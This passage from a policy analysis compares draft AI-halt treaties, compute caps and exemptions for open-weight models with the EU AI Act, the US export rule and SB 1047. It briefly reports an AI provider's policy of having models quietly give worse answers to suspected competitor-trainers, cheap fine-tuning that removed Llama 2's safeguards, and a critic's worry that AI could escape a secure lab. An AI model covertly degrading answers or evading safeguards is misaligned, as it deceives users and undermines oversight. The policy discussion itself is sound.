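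It also does not guarantee compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips, or offer benefits such as subsidised electricity to owners who move them. They also note that the US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property. A university that kept legal title to its chips might find it harder to claim that the government had taken them, even if it now had to pay a hosting fee.

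### Pooled resources for member countries

The MIRI draft is much vaguer about pooling, which appears in the staged plan leading up to the agreement. In the second stage, Scher and colleagues propose "pooled resource mechanisms" so that countries can benefit from AI without paying for complete programmes of their own. In the third, the United States, China and other countries would invest in shared research infrastructure. Scher and colleagues describe the plan as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

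The treaty would take effect in the fourth stage, and none of its articles creates a shared computing pool. Members of the Executive Council would pay for the coalition's regular budget, but the draft sets none of it aside for researchers' computing. The offer of computing is made to countries, so a volunteer group or small company would depend on its government to pass some on.

O'Keefe's plan has firmer terms, requiring the countries that gained most from frontier AI to contribute to programmes for the rest. The recipients would take the lead in deciding what those programmes offered. The options are subsidised access to frontier models, help with adapting models to local needs, computing reserved for running models, support for domestic expertise, and cash. The reserved computing could run an open model as easily as a closed one, but only cash and support for domestic expertise would be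 likely to help someone train a new model.

O'Keefe's main worry about generous sharing is that a country might leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received. He concludes that benefits must strengthen the recipient but still be safe if it defects. These aims conflict directly for open weights, because no provider can take them back. The kinds of help that would make a country most independent are also those that other members would find riskiest to give. However, his proposed agreement would leave the regulation of models without dangerous capabilities to national law, so it need not prevent their release.

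He also admits that nobody has solved the funding problem, which has long troubled arms-control agreements. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI's current course could exclude billions of people, mostly outside rich countries, from its benefits, and that existing governance has no systematic way to deal with this.

### How much computing researchers would need

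A pool large enough for lawful academic research would be fairly cheap. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, one H100 would take about 117 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a model with seven billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 1,170 chip-days, or 28,000 chip-hours. The table gives the share of a pool's yearly capacity that one such run would use.

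| H100s in the pool | Time for the run on the whole pool | Share of a year's capacity | Runs possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 days | 3.2% | 31 |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 0.32% | 312 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 0.032% | 3,100 |
| 24,000 | 70 minutes | 0.013% | 7,500 |

The last row is roughly the size of JUPITER, counting each of its chips as an H100. JUPITER is a supercomputer with about 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips that opened at Jülich in Germany in 2025. It belongs to EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, and is one of the programme's "AI factories" for researchers and companies. The American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, began as a pilot in 2024 and matches researchers with computing that federal agencies and companies provide. The task force that designed it had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. At MIRI's price, a 10^23 run would cost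 about $100,000, or 1/26,000 of that sum.

These figures slightly overstate how much AI research the pools could support. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, the faster option, and leave out the computing that projects use on failed runs and small experiments. Both public programmes also serve many sciences besides AI. Even if a project used five times as much computing as its final run, a pool of 1,000 H100s could support about 60 projects a year. At the draft's 2025 prices, those chips would cost about $31 million.

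A cap on training would also make public computing pools more competitive. Companies can now spend far more on one model than any university can. If nobody could legally exceed 10^24 FLOP, a pool of 1,000 chips could train a model at the limit in 12 days, so a fairly small country could match the largest company's biggest new training run. The country would still lack the company's older models and unpublished methods, but this is a better answer to the concentration objection than anything the drafters have written about pooling.

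Pooling would also make inspections easier, because the American and Chinese inspectors could work permanently at one site instead of travelling between departments. Governments could start a pool with the chips they bought from owners during consolidation, though Scher and colleagues don't suggest this. Someone would still have to choose between applicants, and volunteers with no employer might do badly if the pool accepted proposals only from institutions. A pool could also require its users to publish their weights in return for computing time.

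### A single laboratory above the cap

MAGIC would work on models that nobody else was allowed to build. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that member countries order cloud companies to block any other training run above 10^24 FLOP, the same threshold as the MIRI draft's ban, and that the countries lower this limit as algorithms improve. Work on specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue outside MAGIC.

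The scientists would begin with models of about GPT-4's level and redesign them to be easier to understand and more clearly limited in what they can do. They would next try to build systems that they could prove safe and that matched existing abilities, and only then make those systems more capable. If they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first useful products to be narrow scientific tools, perhaps successors to AlphaFold, and propose sharing them with all members after safety checks.

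The consortium would be much less open than a university. It would disconnect its most sensitive systems from outside networks, divide its staff into separate groups and monitor their private lives. Staff could go to prison for disclosing secrets and could not take similar jobs after leaving. Even scientists from member countries would see only research that the consortium had vetted. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that if a method for getting the same abilities from a smaller model became public, it could make the largest models far more powerful. Their proposal doesn't provide for publishing weights, and one of its four founding principles is to prevent advanced models from spreading outside MAGIC.

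The one possible benefit for outside developers is a "compute bank", which a footnote describes as part of "some versions" of the plan. It would let people use MAGIC's computing remotely while its staff monitored what they did. The paper does not describe who could apply or how much computing the bank would have.

*A Narrow Path* proposes a similar laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), among the international institutions that would follow its first phase. In an online discussion of the plan, one reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and API subscriptions like an ordinary company, which might win over the industry. This would also give GUARD an income, but it would make GUARD the only vendor of the most capable AI, with a financial reason to keep its weights private.

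### Whether an exemption defeats the purpose of the cap

The 2023 treaty by Miotti and Wasil does not mention MAGIC. MAGIC's exemption comes from their policy paper *Taking control* (2023), and one participant in a discussion of the treaty, *International treaty for global compute caps*, objected to it strongly. The case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build very capable AI safely. If that is true, the critic argued, a system could escape from an international laboratory as easily as from a company or an army, whatever the security.

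The critic also thought that an exception for MAGIC would be unjustified wherever the cap was set. If the cap was low enough for anyone to exceed it safely, countries would want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it was so high that nobody could be sure of exceeding it safely, exceeding it would be unsafe for MAGIC too. The critic thought people might accept a rule with no exceptions, but would not accept being told that a more responsible group would build dangerous AI for them.

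Supporters of MAGIC would reply that danger depends on how a model is developed as well as on its size. *Taking control* argues that a global cap would let the laboratory study how to control AI without being drawn into a race. A company that stops to investigate a strange result may lose its lead, but MAGIC would have no legal competitors and could abandon a training run without losing customers.

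This reply is fairly good for training runs slightly above the cap. Because the drafters set the cap below the level they expect to be dangerous, one laboratory could make a few small increases and study each result, but fifty laboratories doing the same would create many more chances for a mistake. A treaty can therefore consistently allow one careful group to take a risk that it forbids to everyone else.

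The argument is much less convincing as MAGIC moves towards very powerful systems. Hausenloy and colleagues would require proof of safety, but they concede that there is little experimental evidence yet for the safer designs they have in mind. A system that behaves well at one level of ability may not do so at the next, and MAGIC would have to judge whether it will before building the more capable version. Its managers would also have an interest in finding the next step safe, since otherwise they would have much less to do.

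Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the joint laboratory for the end of the halt. Their possible conditions for lifting the limits include a research field with years of success on alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They doubt that an international body would know how to control advanced AI any better than a company does today. Their draft still partly has the problem the critic describes, because the CTB could authorise particular runs above the ban's threshold.

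Someone would still have to decide when the conditions for ending the halt had been met. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed-length halt and a new organisation, founded when the halt begins, to set the conditions for safe development afterwards. This would keep the decision away from a laboratory that wanted to start work. Open developers would find a fixed halt easier to plan around than an open-ended one, but the new organisation could set conditions that no open release would meet.

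### Who would control a joint laboratory

Open-source critics object to a monopoly on AI even if it is careful. Howard objected to leaving AI to a few licensed organisations, and MAGIC would leave it to one. Its members would be states, so even citizens of member countries would have little direct say over its research and no right to inspect its models.

Hausenloy and colleagues answer that a handful of American companies already make these decisions in private. Under MAGIC, smaller states would have at least some influence over the direction of research and would share in its results, and the founders would have to let every country join. *Taking control* calls this democratic oversight. But neither paper gives voting rules, so it is hard to tell whether a small country would have any power over the laboratory or would only receive what the laboratory chose to share. Hausenloy and colleagues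 also expect security to limit who takes part in the most advanced research, so a country could observe the cap without having any scientists in the laboratory.

They acknowledge that one laboratory might be slower than several with different ideas, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That would spread control among research directors, but secrets could leak from each additional site.

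Other proposals would create several rival projects. Robinson, Segerie and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that states they call "bridge powers" could build frontier models together, and need to do so to protect their sovereignty and economies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines international oversight with an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. A country might trust its own alliance's laboratory more than a global one, but the alliances would then be racing each other, which MAGIC's supporters want to prevent. Any of these projects that trained models above 10^24 FLOP would also need an exemption from the MIRI draft's ban.

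*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that an international organisation control computing resources and that each participating country be able to monitor and halt dangerous development anywhere in the world. Unlike under the MIRI draft, two governments could not run the system alone. But a research group using the shared computers might have to worry about interference from dozens of governments, and the proposal would not improve its access to the weights.

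## How open-source critics have received the exemptions

Open-source developers have written a great deal against pausing AI, licensing models and banning open weights, but very little about the exemptions in the draft treaties. No major open-source organisation appears to have published a detailed reply to the MIRI draft's exemption for small training runs, its 16-chip limit or its cap on post-training. Most of the well-known criticism is older than that draft or is about a different proposal. The better evidence comes from the European Union, the US Commerce Department and California's legislature, where concessions to open models were written into rules or bills and critics could respond to the exact wording.

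### The pause debate of 2023

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a week of essays on whether governments should pause AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a proposed pause that would exempt smaller models or send them to a regulator like the FDA, which approves American medicines. Alexander lists the main disagreements as whether a pause could work, whether it would be good, and when to start and lift it. He does not include how large a model should be before the rules apply.

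In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open models, opposed any AI pause. She thinks countries would be very unlikely to agree on a global one, and that the government needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. When a reader commented that a temporary pause could lead to stronger international rules, she answered that supporters could not assume it would.

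Her main argument is that safety researchers learn by testing ideas on strong models and correcting their mistakes, and that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. She adds that neural networks are unusually easy to correct, because a researcher can read every weight and calculate which small changes would improve the model's behaviour. She does not apply this point to open models, but it fits them well, because the work requires access to the weights.

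Belrose also predicted that during a pause, officials would insist on approving safety research, which would slow it down as the FDA slows medical research. The MIRI draft partly avoids this, since small runs need no approval and the CTB can exempt safety evaluations. She expected companies to exploit the definition of a "frontier" model, for example by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently. The MIRI draft makes this harder by counting FLOP, and it restricts research into efficient training to prevent the remaining ways around the limits. That restriction would burden open developers, who publish much of this research.

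She also pointed out that most pause proposals ignored chip research. If price-performance kept doubling every two and a half years, buyers would get 16 times as much computing for their money after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Unlike the proposals she was criticising, the MIRI draft restricts chip research.

Belrose refers readers to another participant, Quintin Pope, for the argument that AI already tends to concentrate power. Pope thought a pause that affected every leading laboratory equally would probably spread power more widely, because others could catch up, while one that affected only half of them would help the rest pull ahead. The MIRI draft does fairly well by that test, since it stops all new large training runs. But companies could keep running closed models that nobody else would be allowed to match, whereas Pope also wanted governments to prevent long-lasting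 gaps between the AI available to the public and the AI available to the wealthy and the security services.

Pope's warning about approval panels applies more directly to the exemptions. He imagined a system in which anyone who wanted to adapt an AI to a new purpose had to persuade a panel of officials with broad discretion. Political groups would fight to control the panel because it could veto any application it disliked. He preferred panels that could decide only on narrow safety grounds, using the most objective measures available. A fixed FLOP threshold is about as objective as a rule can be, so the MIRI draft's free band meets his standard. Its middle band does not, because either inspector can refuse a run and the draft does not limit the reasons. ControlAI's licences for applications would also come close to what he feared.

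In the same year, Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* rejected any rule aimed at making models themselves safe rather than governing how people use them. A more generous exemption would not answer his argument that licensing concentrates power, because his concern is who would hold the models above the threshold, and raising it only makes those models stronger.

### Replies to the drafts themselves

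Most of the online discussion of Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft treaty came from people who already worried about superintelligence. One critic opposed the exemption for an international laboratory and doubted that some countries would accept the promise to share benefits. The critic wanted fewer exemptions and did not ask what would happen to open models.

In announcing the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues called the work ongoing and invited readers to engage with the details and help improve them. They planned further posts on evasion, the reasoning behind the thresholds, the danger of authoritarianism and comparisons with other international arrangements, but not on open models, although they said they hoped to keep the research limits narrow enough to have a negligible effect on fields outside AI.

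Open-source organisations have not responded in detail, and the reason is unclear. They may find the exemptions worthless, or acceptable, or not worth studying while no government supports the treaty. Campaigners usually respond to what officials are about to do, and in 2026 officials in Washington were considering other proposals.

### Two letters in July 2026

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and 20 other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, it appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The letter does not mention China, but its backers discussed it. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) quotes Michele Catasta, president of the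 software company Replit, as saying that such a ban would set an awful precedent.

The letter is therefore evidence of the industry's view on banning released models, and only indirectly of its view on treaties that cap training. Several of its arguments are still relevant to the drafts. The signatories concede that nobody can control weights after their release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of comparable ability. The MIRI draft would let defenders keep every open model already in circulation, but a defender who needed a stronger one would have to ask a company with a closed model.

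The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is close to the marginal-risk objection but far from the approach of the drafters, Scher and colleagues, who want to act before anyone can demonstrate the harm. The signatories also ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Taken literally, "premature" leaves room for later restrictions, but the signatories don't indicate what would justify them.

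The letter asks governments to give startups and researchers more access to computing, and to pay for shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. The drafts have either no provisions for these requests or only brief ones, and the MIRI draft mentions pooled resources only in its staged plan. The letter also recommends saving frontier-scale models for frontier problems and using efficient, specialised ones everywhere else. A drafter could quote that passage in favour of a cap, because it suggests that most users would lose little if new models stayed small. The signatories would answer that they also want the frontier to stay "plural", with many developers working there.

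The letter's position on distillation conflicts with Aguirre's draft. Its signatories defend the practice as normal and widely used, and ask lawmakers to punish only unlawful extraction from closed models. They had copying disputes in mind, not compute accounting, but Aguirre's way of counting computation would discourage distillation.

More companies signed over the following days. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had joined, although they mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic had not. By early August the list had reached 235 companies, according to the software developer Simon Willison, whose *Open letters about AI development* (2026) compares the summer's letters. Anthropic published its own position three days after the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation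 and warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter does not mention open models, thresholds or exemptions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, reproduces its full text and the companies' reactions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

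OpenAI endorsed both letters within days. In its statement on pacing, it said it hoped to work on the tools "alongside other labs and the open-source community". Meta had signed the open-weights letter as a company, and its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the one on pacing. These supporters evidently don't think that slowing the frontier requires ending open weights. But neither letter sets out what an open developer would be allowed to do during a slowdown, and the treaty drafts are most specific and most restrictive on that point.

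The signatories' own explanations suggest something much milder than the MIRI draft. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still faster than today's. Samuel Hammond, a policy writer, suggests an industry consortium that would have narrow antitrust exemptions, pay for outside evaluations and enforce coordinated delays. Such an agreement would bind only its members, so a university or volunteer project outside it would not need an exemption.

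It is unclear how long open development would stay exempt. Hammond says one sign that society is struggling to keep up is the short time cyber defenders have before open-weight versions of Anthropic's Mythos appear. If the leading companies agreed to wait while open developers kept catching up, the companies would have a strong reason to ask for the rule to cover everyone.

Mowshowitz reports that some opponents treat any preparation for a slowdown as a step towards international tyranny. This is a supporter's account, and none of the opponents he describes discusses exemptions for open models. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter from the other direction because he thought it played down the danger. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress that summer, he called the employees' petition "very important" and open source an "important part of the ecosystem", according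 to a reporter's notes cited in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, objected to relying on closed models. His example was an Anthropic policy under which its models could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski argued that the company had assumed the decision was its to make, and that a company that controls access starts to see itself as a governor. His objection bears on the exemptions indirectly, because it applies to structured access, which several drafters offer as a substitute for open weights.

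Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects* and has worked on Ai2's open models, replied to people who feared an open-weight equivalent of Mythos. According to the summary in 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he thinks they treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed and forget that someone who downloads weights still needs the computing power and software to use them well. A treaty drafter might welcome his second argument. If hardware limits what people can do with a large model, governments can reduce the danger by monitoring chips and leaving the weights alone, which is roughly what the MIRI draft does with existing models. However, this safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because even an exempt cluster could run a very large model.

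| Critic | What they were answering | Treatment of exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Belrose, 2023 | A pause, global or partial | Rejects the pause; predicts loopholes and slow approvals |
| Pope, 2023 | Rules that concentrate power | Accepts some rules; opposes approval panels with wide discretion |
| Howard, 2023 | Licensing of models | Rejects regulating models instead of uses |
| Open-weights letter, 2026 | A possible US ban on Chinese models | Opposes prohibition; asks for computing; no view on thresholds |
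| Konwinski, 2026 | Companies that control access to the frontier | Objects to closed access, the drafters' substitute |
| Lambert, 2026 | Fear of open models after Mythos | Disputes the added risk; no view on thresholds |

### Europe's exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most developed exemption for open models, and open-source groups had lobbied for it. In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and others, who accepted that there would be a law, published a joint paper asking for better exemptions. They wanted lawmakers to make clear that posting AI components in a public repository would not by itself bring a developer under the Act, and to make duties on large general models proportionate to the developer's means.

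Open-source critics got a good part of what they wanted. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for the companies that build on their models. Providers are exempt from this if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Ai2 would find the summary easy because it publishes all its data, while a developer that releases its weights but not its data would have to disclose more than it does now.

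The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Open developers must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering, just as closed developers must. Protecting weights from theft makes little sense once anyone can download them, so the Act fits open models badly at the size where its duties become heavy.

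Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model that can generate text, speech, images or video usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. To qualify for the exemption, its licence must let people use, change and share the model freely. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use, or that caps the number of users, does not qualify. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 would therefore seem to fail, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. A developer who charges for the model also loses the exemption.

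The guidelines are generous to people who modify models. Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and even then only for the modification. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A third of that is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 17 times the MIRI draft's post-training limit.

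The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Two months of enforcement is too short to show how officials will treat an open developer who makes a mistake.

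The reactions of companies that release weights depended partly on size. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The exemption offered Meta little, since training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold, and it was doubtful that the model's licence qualified anyway. The French company Mistral signed the code, although its chief executive had joined other European business leaders that month in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. Signing is a practical way to deal with a regulator and does not prove that Mistral was satisfied.

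The Act's thresholds are far above the MIRI draft's. A fully open 32-billion-parameter model trained on six trillion tokens, which the MIRI draft would ban, would need only a data summary and a copyright policy in Europe. If open-source groups are content with the European exemption, a treaty negotiator can infer very little about how they would receive one that starts and ends at much lower thresholds.

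### The American export rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule on AI exports that controlled model weights for the first time. The controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and left out any model whose weights had been published. The Commerce Department said that the benefits of letting people publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models".

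The rule had two further concessions. It allowed people to train a published model further, up to a limit that ordinary fine-tuning would never reach. It also did not control closed models less powerful than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. Each stronger open release would therefore have automatically freed more closed models from the controls. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the limits tighten as algorithms improve.

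The exemption had almost no immediate effect. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, was trained with well under half the threshold amount of compute, so the exemption mainly concerned models that did not exist yet. The word "currently" suggested that the exemption might not last.

Open weights were a secondary controversy. Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it came out, but over its limits on selling chips abroad, which the exemption for open weights did not affect. People who wanted tighter controls called the exemption a loophole, since anyone abroad could download and adapt a strong open model while officials guarded the closed ones. An exemption that satisfies open developers can easily lose the support of the people who asked for the rule.

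The exemption was never tested in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. That left only the narrow controls on closed AI software that Cremean describes. Open developers in the United States therefore face no export controls on weights, but the absence of controls protects them less securely than an exemption in a lasting law would.

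### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best test of whether concessions change open-source critics' minds, because legislators rewrote it several times in 2024 in response to them. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill that February. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models that performed about as well. Developers had to be able to shut a model down completely, including copies and modified versions made by others. No open developer could do that, so critics called the bill a ban on large open models.

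Legislators then made three changes that mattered to open developers.

- The shutdown duty applied only to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled.
- A model was covered only if its training cost more than $100 million as well as exceeding the compute threshold, so cheaper computing would not gradually bring in small developers.
- Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Below that, the result counted as a derivative of the original.

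The August version also dropped a proposed new state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of meeting the stricter standard in earlier drafts. Developers still had to try to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

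At least one prominent critic changed his view because of the amendments. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a supporter of open technology, had worried that a fixed FLOP threshold would eventually cover everything and that the shutdown duty could amount to a ban on open source. He wrote that later versions had resolved both concerns. Anthropic asked for changes in July and wrote in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. However, its requests had mainly concerned how the state would enforce the law, and it does not release its main models' weights.

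Most critics continued to oppose the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the August amendments as window dressing. Meta, which had argued in June that releasing open models under the bill would carry unmanageable legal risk, opposed it until the end. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI sent Wiener a joint letter in August raising concerns about the bill's effect on open development. Howard had argued that the law should regulate the deployment of finished systems and not the release of weights, so changing the thresholds could not resolve his objection.

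Some critics kept attacking provisions that legislators had already changed. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in August 2024 that the "kill switch" would deter people who feared that software they had built on might be deleted. By then, as Wiener pointed out, the shutdown duty no longer covered copies outside the developer's control. News of amendments may spread more slowly than alarm about a bill's first version, or open developers may not have trusted officials to keep the narrower reading.

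The complaint about other people's modifications had more substance, and the amendments made one part of the problem worse. The $10 million threshold protected small developers from becoming responsible for a large model, but it left the original developer responsible for every low-cost modification, including the ones most likely to be malicious. Researchers had shown that fine-tuning costing less than $200 could strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2. One participant in an online discussion of open-source bans had described liability for any harm a model causes as an implicit ban. SB 1047 required only reasonable care, a much weaker standard, but a company that could not see what users did with its weights had no clear idea what a court would consider reasonable.

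Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The $100 million floor that limited the bill to expensive models had been a concession to small and open developers.

A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but has no shutdown duty. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law a positive step. The compute threshold had stayed at 10^26 FLOP, so the size of the exempt range can't explain Meta's change of position. But SB 53 dropped the duty of care over derivatives, which would have made developers legally responsible for what other people did with a model after its release.

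### How the laws compare with the drafts

| Rule | Where an open developer's main duties begin | Further training of someone else's model | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Free of a provider's duties up to a third of the original's computation | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US export rule | No threshold if the weights are public | Free for any ordinary fine-tuning | Abandoned in May 2025 |
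| SB 1047, final version | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | The original developer stays responsible below 3 × 10^25 FLOP or $10 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP for approval, 10^24 for the ban | Free below 10^22 FLOP, banned above 10^23 | No government has adopted it |

The critics who changed their minds did so when a provision that would have made open release impossible was dropped. The clearest case is Buterin's concern about the shutdown duty. The equivalent in the treaty drafts would be to drop Miotti's ban on possessing models above the threshold, or Aguirre's requirement of a killswitch that nobody can remove. The MIRI draft has neither provision. It also does not make developers liable for what strangers do with their weights, which was the longest-lasting complaint in California. Aguirre's joint and several liability would revive that complaint in a stronger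 form because, except for the systems he exempts, developers would be liable even if they had taken due care.

The drafts offer critics much less on size. California's compute threshold was a hundred times higher than the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, and its fine-tuning threshold was 300 times higher than the draft's post-training ban. Even so, the amended bill did not win over Meta or Andreessen Horowitz. Some of that opposition was about liability, which the MIRI draft leaves out, and some came from investors who might have opposed any binding rule. The models between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP come from universities and nonprofits, which could reasonably react quite differently from either company. The laws of 2024 and 2025 don't show how those groups would respond to a limit on training, because none of the laws stopped anyone from training a model that size.
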